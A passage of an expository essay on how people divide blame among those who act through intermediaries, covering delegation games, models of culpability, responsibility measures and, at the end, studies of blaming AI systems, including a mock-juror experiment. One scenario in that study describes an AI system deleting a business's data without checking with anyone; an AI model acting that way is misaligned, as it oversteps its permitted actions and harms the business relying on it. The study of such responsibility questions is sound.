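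The studies also include no version in which Adam attacks Veronica himself, so they cannot show whether hiring Ben reduced Adam's blame. They do show that people can blame the person who carries out an act more than the person who instructs them to do it.

### When people blame the decision-maker more

People sometimes blame whoever made a decision more than whoever carried it out. Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues, in *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, gave 144 participants a story about an oil spill involving three companies. Average blame was 78.8 out of 100 for the company that made the decisions about installing the faulty rig, 60.8 for the company that installed it, and 46.5 for the company that owned it.

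The comparison is not clean, because the company that made the decisions was also at fault for failing to trigger the rig's fail-safe. A later experiment with 164 participants avoided this problem. In its scenario, the chairman of a company came up with a profitable programme that would harm the environment and decided to go ahead with it, and the vice president planned it and carried it out. Participants gave the chairman an average of 73.2 and the vice president 63.9 on a scale combining blame and intention.

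In both stories the harm was an accident or a side effect. Gantman and colleagues point out that participants may have thought the executor did not fully realise what would happen. Ben attacked Veronica himself, so he must have known what he was doing. The vice president was also a subordinate, while Ben was a stranger who was free to walk away. How people divide blame seems to depend on what each party knew and how free each was, as well as on who acted last.

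### Games with real money

Participants have no money at stake when they give ratings, and they may choose answers that they think sound right. Economists have studied the same question with games in which players can spend real money to punish one another. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) ran one such game with students in Zurich for *Shifting the Blame*.

Each group has four players: a "dictator" (economists' term for the person who decides how to divide money), a second player and two receivers. They share 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. The fair division gives each player 5 points, while the unfair one gives the dictator and the second player 9 each and the receivers 1 each. The dictator can choose a division or hand the choice to the second player, who cannot refuse. One receiver, picked at random, can then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the other players.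 Every receiver decides in advance what to do in each situation.

In one variant, the dictator could hand the choice to a computerised die instead of to the second player. Everyone knew the die had a 40% chance of picking the unfair division. The table shows the average number of points receivers took away when the division was unfair.

| Who chose the unfair division | Taken from the dictator | Taken from the second player | Total |
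|---|---|---|---|
| Main game: the dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| Main game: the second player | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| Die variant: the dictator | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| Die variant: the die | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

Handing the choice to the second player reduced the dictator's punishment by 69%. Total punishment barely changed, so the second player received nearly all the punishment the dictator avoided. The rules may have encouraged this, because a receiver who used all seven points on the second player had none left for the dictator. But receivers could have split the points evenly, and most of those who punished took more from the second player than from the dictator.

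The die protected the dictator less, reducing punishment by 36%. Receivers could not punish the die, and they shifted little of the punishment to the second player, who had done nothing. Part of this reduction makes sense, since a dictator who used the die had at least given the receivers a 60% chance of a fair division. But punishment also depended on luck. When the die picked the fair division, receivers took only 0.56 points from a dictator who had made the same choice to use it.

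Bartling and Fischbacher propose a formula for how receivers assign responsibility. A player's responsibility is the share of the increase in the probability of the unfair outcome that the player's move caused. Let p be the probability of an unfair division before anyone moves, and b the probability that a second player who gets the choice will be unfair. Handing over the choice changes the probability from p to b, and an unfair choice by the second player then raises it from b to 1. If b is greater than p:

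dictator's share = (b − p) / (1 − p)

second player's share = (1 − b) / (1 − p)

If b is smaller than p, handing over the choice made an unfair division less likely, and the dictator's share is zero. In the main game, 17% of dictators chose the unfair division themselves and 56% handed over the choice. Of the second players who received it, 40% chose the unfair division, so b is 0.40 and p is about 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40 = 0.39. The dictator's share is then (0.40 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 2%.

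Across versions of the game, this measure explained 42% of the variation in punishment, compared with 21% for a measure based only on the outcome and 29% for one based on how unkind each player's intentions were. Yet dictators who handed over the choice still received about a quarter of the punishment, far more than 2%. Receivers seem to have punished them for not guaranteeing a fair division, which, as Bartling and Fischbacher note, the dictators could have done.

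The pattern was stable when 96 other students played the game ten times. Receivers did not become harsher towards dictators who delegated, even after seeing repeatedly how it turned out. (Dictators also delegated about three times as often when receivers could punish them, which suggests that many expected the protection.)

### Intermediaries with little or no choice

The second player in Zurich could have been fair, so it was reasonable to hold that player responsible. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) tested whether an intermediary still protects the first player from punishment even when the intermediary has no real choice. The first player can divide $10 with a recipient or sell the right to do so to an intermediary for between $5 and $10. The intermediary cannot refuse the sale and must keep at least the price paid. If the price is $10, the intermediary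 has to keep everything and the recipient gets nothing, just as if the first player had kept the $10. An observer can then reduce the first player's earnings, at no cost to the observer, but not the intermediary's.

Observers took an average of $5.22 from first players who kept the whole $10 and $4.30 from those who sold the right for $10, a reduction of 18%. For a profit of $9, the averages were $4.00 and $3.59 when the recipient got $1 either way. For $7, they were almost identical, at $2.03 and $2.02. The intermediary reduced punishment only when the first player had been very greedy. Of the 64 participants, 36 at least once punished keeping the money more harshly than selling the right, and 28 never did.

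A sale might look like ordinary business, so Coffman ran another version with 24 participants and no selling. The first player could let the recipient start with the $10, then require an intermediary to take money from the recipient and give it to the first player. When the first player got all $10 through the intermediary, punishment averaged $6.38, compared with $7.67 when the first player kept the $10 directly, again a reduction of about 17%.

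The drop in punishment disappeared in a third game, in which the first player decided whether to let another player take money too. First players who made $10 lost an average of $3.67 to punishment if they allowed this and $4.08 if they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only seven participants punished the two cases differently. Coffman concludes that an intermediary lowers punishment by distancing the first player from the outcome, so merely involving another person isn't enough. In a separate study of charitable giving, Coffman found that rewards also fell, so an intermediary may weaken both credit and blame.

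A thesis chapter by Oexl describes a game that falls between Coffman's and the one in Zurich. The dictator can divide $20 equally among four people or choose one of two unfair divisions, which differ only in which recipient loses more. The dictator can also delegate the choice to an intermediary, who has only the two unfair options, so delegating rules out a fair result. Recipients still punished dictators less for an unfair division if the dictators had delegated, and those dictators earned more. Recipients also punished the intermediary more than when the dictator chose directly, but not when the intermediary only started a random draw between the two unfair divisions. Making a choice was apparently enough to attract punishment, even when the intermediary had no fair option.

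Using another person can also backfire. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame?*, the decision-maker chose the division, and in some cases a spokesperson announced it. When there was room for shifting blame, receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily if the spokesperson announced an unfair division. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespeople delivered the news. A manager who makes a harsh decision and sends somebody else to announce it may not get the protection that the Zurich dictators got.

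### How much leniency, and for whom

The drug company experiments and the money games all compare acting through someone else with doing the same kind of thing directly, and in all of them the first party was usually treated more leniently for acting through someone else. The first party is therefore blamed less than they would be for acting directly, not just less than the executor. Coffman's result shows this most clearly because observers could punish only the first player.

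People are much more lenient when the intermediary is free to choose. Punishment fell by 69% when the second player could have chosen fairness and by 18% when the intermediary had no choice. These games also differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but the ratings of company X fit the same pattern. The gap in those ratings was half as large when Y was a hired front instead of an independent buyer. Some of the leniency is therefore reasonable, because a person who leaves a real choice to someone else has decided less. The leniency that remains when the intermediary has no real choice is small and harder to justify.

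In the loan case, these findings apply to the officer who tells a colleague to refuse the applicant. Someone who hears only about that refusal would probably judge the officer a little less harshly than an officer who refused alone. An auditor who compares the two refusals and knows the officer understood that the applicant qualified should see little difference between them. The colleague would probably also get a substantial share of the blame, particularly if they had read the file and could have said no to the officer.

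Apart from the die, all the intermediaries in these studies were people or firms. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, have since studied causal chains that include an AI system. Like the die, an AI system can't be fined, but people may see it as making a choice, like the second player. The die and the second player gave the dictator very different amounts of protection.

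## The view that intention, control and foresight explain the effect of distance

An officer who tells a colleague to refuse an applicant has less control over the outcome, and less reason to be sure of it, than an officer who refuses the applicant directly, because the colleague might object or notice something in the file. People who judge the delegating officer leniently may be responding to these differences, and to distance only as a sign of them.

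If this view is right, distance should stop mattering once observers know that a near agent and a distant one intended, controlled and foresaw the same things. Changing what an agent intended or foresaw should also change blame when the distance stays the same. The drug company experiments only partly fit these predictions, because people who read a single version were still somewhat lenient when company X had arranged the price rise itself. To make more exact predictions, psychologists need an account of how people get from a harm to a judgment of blame. The two accounts below are the most detailed.

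### Blame as a judgment about control

Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, treats blame mainly as a judgment about how much control a person had. He divides a harmful episode into what the person had in mind, what they did and what came of it. Observers assess the links between these elements:

- Mind to behaviour: did the person choose the act freely, and understand what it meant?
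- Behaviour to consequence: how much did the act contribute to the harm?
- Mind to consequence: did the person want the harm or foresee it?

Each link can be strong, weak or anything in between. Applied to the officer in the loan case, the model gives roughly the following.

| Version | Mind to behaviour | Behaviour to consequence | Mind to consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | Strong | Strong | Strong, if the officer knew that the applicant qualified |
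| Colleague | Strong, since the officer chose to give the instruction | Weaker, since the colleague could have said no | Slightly weaker, for the same reason |
| Sign-off | Weaker, if the officer did not understand the recommendation | Shared with the AI system | Weak, unless the officer checked the file |
| Monitoring | Weak, if the officer never noticed the case | Depends on whether the officer could have stepped in | Weak, unless the officer noticed |
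| Unattended | None | None | None |

Alicke treats distance as one part of the middle link, along with whether the act had rival causes, whether it was enough to produce the harm, and whether the harm would have happened anyway. He illustrates the last with an experiment by Wells and Gavanski, in which an employer orders a dish for an employee, who dies of an allergy to the wine in it. People saw the employer's choice as more of a cause when the other dish he had considered contained no wine than when both dishes did, although he was equally close to the death in both versions of the story.

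People can also lose control through their own fault. In one of Alicke's examples, a man locks himself out of his house while an appliance is running, and the house catches fire. He can do nothing once the door is shut, but people can still blame him for shutting it. Alicke calls this process control. It suggests that if a bank manager switches on an unattended system, knowing that nobody will check its refusals, being absent when a refusal goes wrong will do little to reduce the manager's blame.

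Alicke thinks that people's immediate reactions to an event and the people in it bias how they weigh these links. A bad reaction makes them want to blame someone, so they may demand less evidence, exaggerate how much control the person had, or look for facts that support the blame. He calls this blame validation. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), he had people read about a driver who was speeding when he had an accident. They named the driver as the main cause more often if he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents.

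In another of Alicke's studies, a homeowner shoots a man he takes for an intruder. In one version the man is a violent burglar, and in the other he is the boyfriend of the homeowner's daughter, who has come to collect some clothes. When the victim was the boyfriend, participants thought that the homeowner's two beers and bad mood had played a larger part in the shooting. But these ratings did not explain how much participants blamed him. Alicke concludes that participants reacted to the outcome, blamed the homeowner for it, and adjusted their judgments of the causes to fit.

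Observers' judgments about foresight are ambiguous evidence for this view. Suppose observers blame a distant officer less and also say that the officer could not have foreseen the harm. The perceived lack of foresight may have reduced the blame, or observers may have felt lenient and then given a reason for it. To tell these apart, researchers have to vary what the officer could foresee instead of only asking observers about it.

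### The path model

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, propose that people work through a set of questions, and that the answer to one determines which question comes next:

1. Did something happen that violates a norm?
2. Did a person or group cause it?
3. Did they bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were their reasons? If not, should they have prevented it, and could they have?

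Refusing a qualified applicant violates a norm, so people look for someone who caused the refusal. If they find nobody, they may be angry or sad, but they have no one to blame. If an officer acting alone refused the applicant, knowing that the applicant qualified, the refusal was intentional, and people ask why. Prejudice would increase blame, while a wish to spare the applicant a ruinous debt might reduce it. The same applies to an officer who knowingly tells a colleague to refuse, because that officer also intends the refusal.

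By contrast, an officer who signs an AI system's recommendation does so deliberately but may not intend to turn away someone who qualifies. People then ask whether checking was part of the officer's job and whether the officer could have caught the mistake, which requires time, access to the file and the authority to reject the recommendation. They ask the same questions about the monitoring officer. In the unattended version, they have to ask what whoever deployed the system should and could have done.

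Distance matters little in this model. It can make people less sure that someone caused the harm, but Malle and colleagues expect even a modest causal contribution to be enough for people to go on to consider intention. After that, blame depends on reasons, duties and abilities. Some of these can increase with distance. Malle and colleagues cite research showing that people higher in an organisation have stronger duties to prevent harm and receive more blame when it happens. A manager three steps removed from a refusal could therefore deserve more blame than the clerk who sent the letter.

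Knowledge can also affect blame by changing how people see the causes. Three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* compared people who did the same thing but differed in what they knew. Participants rated the more knowledgeable person as more of a cause of the outcome, even when nobody had meant any harm. The difference was explained by participants being able to think of more ways that person might have prevented the outcome. An officer who knows that the AI system tends to misjudge self-employed applicants might therefore seem more of a cause of a wrongful refusal than a colleague who signs the same form without knowing this.

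The evidence for the path model is uneven. Many studies show that intention and foresight matter, but Malle and colleagues acknowledge that few have varied whether a person had a duty to prevent the harm, because most stories make that duty obvious. Earlier research also tested only parts of the model, and the first tests of the whole model came from the authors' own laboratory.

Malle and colleagues accept that emotion can distort blame, but they give more weight to the social pressure that limits this, since people who blame someone in public have to be able to say why, and others can dispute their reasons. Alicke's account leaves more room for people to react first and find reasons later. The two models therefore differ on how observers judge someone they already dislike. If Alicke is right, acting at a distance might not reduce the blame a hated bank receives, because people would see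 it as in control however many steps separated it from the harm.

### Evidence from causal chains

The idea that someone else's choice can relieve an earlier agent of responsibility is much older than these models. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out a version of it in their influential legal study *Causation in the Law*. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes their principle that a second person's "free, deliberate and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility. The principle applies only if the two were not acting together and the second person either meant to cause the harm or recklessly risked it.

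Cheung and colleagues give an example based on Hart and Honoré's work. Someone throws a lit cigarette into a shrub, which catches fire. If a second person then pours petrol on the flames, people are more likely to see the second person as the cause of the damage, but if the wind fans the flames instead, they are more likely to choose the person who threw the cigarette. Experiments have supported the general pattern that people prefer to explain an outcome by a voluntary act rather than a physical event.

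In the loan case, the principle does not protect an officer who tells a colleague to refuse a loan, because the two act together. It might protect a manager who leaves an approval screen open if a colleague uses it to reject an applicant out of spite. Whether an AI system can protect anyone in this way depends on whether people see it as more like the person with the petrol or the wind.

*Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) describes a disagreement among lawyers about proximate cause. Formalists treat it as a factual matter, the same thing people ordinarily mean by "cause". Legal realists think that a court asking whether a cause was proximate is really asking who ought to be held responsible. Cheung and colleagues found that an instructor seems more of a cause when he wanted the victim dead. This fits the realist view better, since his wishes did not change what physically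 happened.

In *Judgments of cause and blame*, Lagnado and Channon (2008) asked people to rate events that led up to a bad outcome. People tended to see later events as more causal than earlier ones, and they gave more blame for acts that were intentional or whose results the person could foresee. Alicke, however, cites studies in which early events seemed more influential, especially when each event led directly to the next.

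A person's position can also matter less than whether they broke a rule. In one experiment that Cheung and colleagues cite, two people performed the same action one after the other, and participants usually picked the later person as the cause. This preference almost disappeared when only the earlier person had violated a norm, even if the norm had nothing to do with the outcome. A bank officer who broke confidentiality rules might therefore seem more of a cause of a refusal than the colleague who issued it, even though the breach didn't contribute to the refusal.

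The intermediary in a chain may also have had little freedom. Cheung and colleagues cite Phillips and Shaw (2015), who argue that when one person acts under constraints created by another, the other person's intentions change how people judge the one who acts, because they change how people see the causes. If a manager alters a file in a way that leads a colleague to refuse a loan, people's judgment of the colleague may depend on whether the manager wanted the refusal or merely made it likely.

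The most direct evidence concerns the length of the causal chain. Engelmann (2022), in *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, describes how people can see a weaker connection between an act and a harm when the act leads to the harm through a chain instead of directly. They can then conclude that the person was less able to foresee the harm, and judge more leniently. *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* also identifies foreseeability as the factor that connects causal distance with leniency. In its experiments, whether the person knew that a causal link existed substantially affected judgments of permissibility and responsibility, while distance itself had only a small effect.

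These results support the view more strongly than studies that only ask people for their reasons, because the researchers changed the causal links and varied what the agent knew. But they do not show that every effect of distance works this way, because the chains varied in length and strength, and neither is the same as another person's free choice.

### Why a longer chain makes harm harder to foresee

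Suppose that an officer, knowing that an applicant qualifies, tells a colleague to refuse the loan. Three things have to happen before the applicant is left without money. The colleague has to comply, the refusal has to survive a review, and other lenders have to say no as well. If each of these has a probability of 0.9 once the previous one has happened, the probability of the whole chain is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 0.73

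With only one such link, the probability of harm would be 0.9. If the harm counts as 100 units, the extra links reduce the expected harm from 90 to about 73. Some leniency towards the officer therefore makes sense, because the instruction was less likely to hurt anyone than an act with a more certain result.

Adding links to a causal chain lowers the probability of harm only to the extent that those links are unreliable. Three links that each hold with probability 0.99 have a combined probability of about 0.97, which is higher than a single link of 0.9. A computer that carries out every command adds a step to the chain but almost no uncertainty. If foresight explains the effect of distance, people who understand this should give very little leniency to someone who acts through a reliable machine.

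The person at the start of a chain can even create a greater risk than the person at the end. Bazargan-Forward gives an example that can be adapted to a gang. A leader's order has a 95% chance of reaching an expert, who succeeds 95% of the time, and a 5% chance of reaching a novice, who succeeds 5% of the time. The order therefore creates a risk of

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

or about 90%. If the novice happens to get the job, the novice's own attempt carries a risk of only 5%. Should it succeed anyway, the leader will have taken the greater risk with the victim's life, despite being further away.

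Observers usually assign blame after the harm, when they know that the action led to it. The relevant probability of harm is still the one the person could have estimated when they acted. Observers who know the outcome may find it hard to judge by that earlier estimate, as Kupfer and colleagues' point about perceived carelessness suggests.

### Measuring responsibility when several people contribute

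Probability does not settle how much each person contributed. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure of this in 2004. It starts from the legal test for a factual cause, which breaks down when two people each do enough to cause the harm, because it would have happened without either one of them. Chockler and Halpern ask instead how far the situation is from one in which the person's act would have been decisive:

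degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. If no set of changes would make it decisive, the score is 0. When an eleven-member committee decides by majority and votes unanimously, five others would have to switch sides before any one member's vote became decisive, so each member's score is 1 / (5 + 1), or 1/6.

Three arrangements at the bank show how the measure works.

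| Arrangement | Other changes needed (k) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An officer instructs a colleague, who refuses, and the refusal needs both of them | 0 | 1 each |
| Two approvers sign a refusal, and either signature would have been enough | 1 | 1/2 each |
| An approver signs, but the refusal would go out whatever the approver did | None would work | 0 |

In the instruction case, the applicant would have got the loan if the officer had kept quiet or if the colleague had declined to follow the instruction. Each act is decisive as things stand, so both people score 1. With two approvers, the refusal would still have gone out if one of them had not signed. Each signature would have been decisive if the other approver had not signed, which is one change, so k is 1.

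The approver in the last row may have a button marked "reject recommendation", but if it is not connected to anything, no change to the other people's behaviour makes it matter. (A score of 0 means only that the signature did not contribute. The approver may still deserve criticism for signing something they knew was wrong.)

The scores do not have to add up to 1. In the instruction case they add up to 2, which fits the heavy blame that participants in Cheung and colleagues' study gave both men.

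The measure also predicts no penalty for being last. Adam, who ordered the attack, and Ben, who carried it out, were both necessary for Veronica's death, so both would score 1. But participants generally rated Ben as more causally responsible, except when Adam had explicitly wanted her dead. Much of the penalty for being last may therefore come from doubts about what the person giving the order intended.

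Chockler and Halpern account for foresight with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. In the three-link example, the officer expected the harm to follow with probability 0.73 and would be fully responsible if it did, so the officer's degree of blame is 0.73. The colleague acts when only two links remain, so the colleague's degree of blame is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. This measure does assign more blame to the colleague, who acts last, because the colleague was more certain that the harm would follow.

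An officer who signs an AI system's recommendation and thinks there is a 10% chance that the applicant qualifies scores 0.1, while an officer who has read the file and knows that the applicant qualifies scores 1. This difference is far larger than any that the length of the chain produces. The score is also too lenient on an officer who was too lazy to look at the file, since not looking lowers it. The path model deals with this by including what the officer should have known and could have found out.

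### Whether distance ought to count

If distance is only a sign of weaker intention, control or foresight, it should affect judgments only when these are unknown. People do not follow this rule exactly, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a mistake.

Joshua Greene, who led the experiments on personal force, thinks that some reactions to directness are mistakes. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) imagines a friend phoning from the trolley tracks to ask for moral advice. Nobody would reply that it depends on whether the friend has to push the man or can use a switch. Cushman and Greene point out that people who notice force influencing their own judgments often reject that influence.

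Greene also explains how a reaction could be sensible in general but wrong in a particular case. People may learn to feel bad about a type of action because it has usually led to harm, and the feeling can persist even when they know that no harm will follow. Many people dislike firing a fake gun at someone, for example. If leniency towards distant agents developed in a similar way, it would be a useful rule of thumb, because people who are far from a harm often have less control over it. It would be a mistake when someone kept full control and used an intermediary to hide that control.

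In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Selim Berker objected to Greene's use of such findings. *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (Greene, 2010) quotes his central argument. Berker argues that Greene either draws a moral conclusion directly from facts about the brain, which is a bad inference, or relies on a moral intuition about which features matter. In the second case, Berker thinks the intuition alone supports the conclusion and the science is irrelevant.

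Greene agrees that science alone cannot establish a moral conclusion but argues that it is still relevant. He compares his argument with one about juries in death penalty cases. Research shows that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions. If we add the moral premise that race ought to be irrelevant, it follows that some of these decisions are unfair. The premise does not come from science, but the conclusion depends on the research.

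Berker also argued that participants' doubts about whether a push would work could explain the experiments' results on force. Greene replies that when his team adjusted for those doubts, the difference between the standard switch and footbridge cases shrank by only about 10%. He does concede that the response times in his 2001 brain imaging study did not support his theory in the way he had thought.

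Greene's reply to the central argument seems right, but it moves the dispute to the moral premise. Few people would claim that muscular force matters morally in itself. It is much more controversial to claim that it makes no moral difference whether someone else carries out the act. Even the people who compared all the versions of company X's behaviour accepted that premise only where X had known about the price rise or arranged it.

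Reflection is also an imperfect guide, because the principles people accept on reflection can depend on something as trivial as the order of the examples. The trained philosophers Cushman and Greene describe, whose judgments depended on which case they saw first, were also about 30% more likely to endorse the doctrine of double effect if they had seen the switching case first. This doctrine treats harm used as a means as worse than harm caused as a side effect.

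### Whether another person's free act reduces one's own responsibility

The legal scholar Sanford Kadish described the belief that causal distance matters as part of "an ingrained view of the world", in which the route from an act to a harm is central to blame. He admitted that the origin of this view is "a bit mysterious". Bazargan-Forward, who quotes him, argues that a better reason to treat the earlier and later person differently is what the later person does to the earlier one.

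In his example, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal drives it and damages someone's property. If the vandal escapes, the worker owes the victims compensation, and the vandal's choice put him in this position. The vandal has therefore wronged both the victims and the worker. If the worker had left the brake off and the wind had moved the bulldozer, he might owe just as much, but nobody would have wronged him.

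On this account, the vandal acts worse than the worker because the vandal commits an additional wrong, and the worker's blame is not reduced. The argument applies only to an earlier agent who did not want the harm. It could cover the manager whose open screen a spiteful colleague misuses, but not an officer who tells a colleague to refuse, because that colleague does what the officer wants.

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another’s Free Intentional Action*, considers an earlier agent who does want the harm. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In one case, he shoots Mouzone himself, knowing that the shot has a 0.8 probability of killing him. In the other, he truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing that this also has a 0.8 probability of leading to Mouzone's death. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone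 and does.

Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases. He directly controls only a movement of his own body, either of his finger on the trigger or of his lips. Either way, he makes the movement to kill Mouzone, foresees that it probably will, and causes the death in the way he planned. Omar can be fully to blame as well. Intention and foresight stay the same across the two cases and only another person's free choice is added, as in a well-controlled experiment.

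Many philosophers disagree. Some hold that Stringer is responsible for what he told Omar, and perhaps for Mouzone's death, but that only Omar is responsible for the act of killing. Anglo-American criminal law would not hold Stringer liable for the murder, because Omar's free choice breaks the causal connection between Stringer's words and the death. Blomberg accepts that there may be practical reasons for this rule but rejects it as a moral principle.

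Other philosophers accept that one person can be fully to blame for another's free act, but only if the two have a closer relationship than Stringer and Omar have. Blomberg cites three proposals: the first person must have authorised the second to act for them, the second must take direction from the first as part of a joint activity, or the second must act directly on the first person's intention. An officer who orders a colleague to refuse a loan could meet all three conditions. The dispute therefore matters less for that officer than for one who shows a colleague damaging information about an applicant and lets the colleague decide.

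## Two views of blame when an AI takes part: it relieves people, or it concentrates blame on them

Researchers disagree about how much blame an officer gets when an AI system, instead of a colleague, comes between the officer and the applicant. Some think the AI system relieves people of blame, either because some of it shifts to the system or because nobody fairly deserves it. Others think people rule out blaming the machine and instead blame the humans nearest to it.

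### The responsibility gap

The idea that AI relieves people of blame comes from philosophy. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. We usually hold people responsible for a machine because they can control it, or at least predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users chose or foresaw. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) gives the example of a patient who dies after an AI triage tool wrongly ranks them as low priority. If the hospital tested the tool properly and the staff had no reason to doubt it, it is hard to name anyone who deserves the blame.

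In the loan case, a gap is most likely in the unattended version. Even there, under Alicke's idea of process control, people can still blame the manager who switched the system on, so there is a gap only if the decision to use it was reasonable.

Some philosophers think society can close such gaps by deciding who should bear the responsibility. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes giving it mainly to people who had a certain kind of control beforehand and expected to benefit personally. At the bank, that would probably mean the managers who chose the system to save money.

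These arguments concern who deserves blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) describes a related worry about whom people actually blame. AI systems might become "responsibility shields" that absorb blame people deserve, so that those people never have to answer for what they did. Experiments can show whether this shielding happens, but not whether there is a responsibility gap, because observers might blame someone who doesn't deserve it.

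### Studies in which people blame machines

An AI system can shield people from blame only if observers are willing to blame the system, and several studies from the early 2020s found that they are. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, compared mistakes by self-driving cars with mistakes by human drivers. Participants took the difficulty of the situation into account for both, but they blamed the self-driving cars more in every kind of situation. Because the study compared machines and people driving separately, it doesn't show that a machine takes blame away from a person who shares the task.

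Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied a much simpler AI that only warns a human driver of a hazard. Participants held an AI-powered warning system partly responsible for what happened, but not a mechanical one, although they regarded both as tools. The AI system also got more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver crashed. According to Neuroscience News, 940 people took part, and Bahrami suggested that people relax their standards when no harm has occurred.

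The result suggests that the AI system in the sign-off version of the loan case could attract some responsibility just by giving advice. But the officer's share need not fall by the same amount. Participants in Cheung and colleagues' study heavily blamed both the man who ordered an attack and the man who carried it out.

In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick tested more directly whether leaving a task to a machine relieves people of blame. They compared drivers and soldiers who caused harm themselves with people who left the same task to a self-driving car or a robot soldier. Participants blamed the people who had left the task to a machine less. The less involved the human was, the more blame shifted to others.

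People may also use AI as an excuse. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three preregistered studies with 1,259 participants, using cases that involved both a human and an AI system. Participants held the AI responsible when the wrongdoing was their own but not when it was somebody else's. If officers behave the same way, an officer who signed a bad refusal may blame the AI system's recommendation, but colleagues may not accept that excuse.

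### Mock jurors and the AI system's share of fault

In each of these studies, participants could blame the machine. A court has to divide fault among people and companies, so a jury that thinks the AI system was at fault must assign the system's share to them. In a preregistered experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues investigated who receives that share.

In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors after learning three legal tests for fault: whether a party failed to take reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the party could have foreseen it. Each juror judged two of four stories about unintended harm. In one, scammers clone a woman's voice from her online videos to fake her kidnapping. In another, an AI system deletes a business's data from a server. The other two concern a leaked manuscript and a harmful weight-loss plan.

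The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI system's user, the company that deployed it, and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks for both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one. Jurors did so in about 38% of answers about the manuscript and the lost data, where the deployer had contributed to the harm, compared with about 13% for the other two stories. One juror assigned the AI system 65% of the fault because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another assigned it 35% for the same deletion but pointed out that it could only do what the deployer allowed.

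The next step was to remove the AI system from the list and see what happened to this share. Three jurors had first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way, but they gave different answers the second time.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror P167, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | not allowed |
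| Juror P099, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | not allowed |
| Juror P033, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | not allowed |

P167 moved the whole 15% to the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues use this as one standard. They call any share that goes to the victim or the user instead "blame leakage":

absolute leakage = rise in victim's share + rise in user's share

For P099 this is 2 + 6 = 8 points, and for P033 it is 15 + 10 = 25 points. P033's figure is larger than the AI system's original 15% because this juror also lowered the deployer's share.

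But P099 may not have changed their mind about anyone. If a juror keeps the three remaining parties in the same proportions, every share has to rise until they add up to 100 again:

expected share = 100 × first share / (100 − AI system's share)

This gives the victim about 12% (1,000 / 85), the deployer 47% and the user 41%, which is exactly what P099 entered. By this second standard, P099's answer contains no leakage, but P033's still does, because the victim's share was about 13 points higher than expected and the user's about 4 points higher.

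The estimate of how often blame leaks therefore depends on the standard. The AI system received some fault in 97 answers. Compared with moving its whole share to the deployer, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of them, or 73%. Compared with keeping the proportions the same, it leaked in 26 out of 95, or 27%. (The second count omits two answers that gave the AI system all the fault, since they leave no proportions to keep. Both counts ignore very small shifts.)

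The range from 27% to 73% reflects different ways of treating the AI system's share of the blame, not a margin of error. The 73% figure suits someone who thinks a deployer should answer completely for its AI system, as an employer does for an employee's wrongs or a manufacturer may for a defective product. The 27% figure follows the usual practice of American courts when a party who shares the fault cannot pay, and it better measures whether jurors changed their view of the humans. Even 27% may be somewhat too high. All the jurors had to leave out the AI system the second time, so there was no comparison group to show how much people change their answers simply because they are asked twice.

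Leakage can cost a victim money even when the proportions stay the same. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's own share of fault, a victim with a $100,000 loss gets $90,000 at 10% fault but $88,000 at 12%. Leakage to the user can also hurt the victim, because users usually have less money than deployers. Nguyen and colleagues propose letting the victim collect the full amount due from any careless deployer or user. Their proposal would not help in the 23 answers in which blame leaked only to the victim.

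The experiment gives the shield view limited support. Almost two-thirds of jurors never assigned any fault to the AI system, and many of those who did still assigned much of the fault to people. Jurors' decisions largely followed the considerations in Malle and colleagues' path model. When jurors thought two parties had both caused the harm by accident, they gave the party with the stronger duty or ability to prevent it at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. If the shares had been shuffled randomly among the parties, this would have happened in about 58% of comparisons.

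### The moral crumple zone

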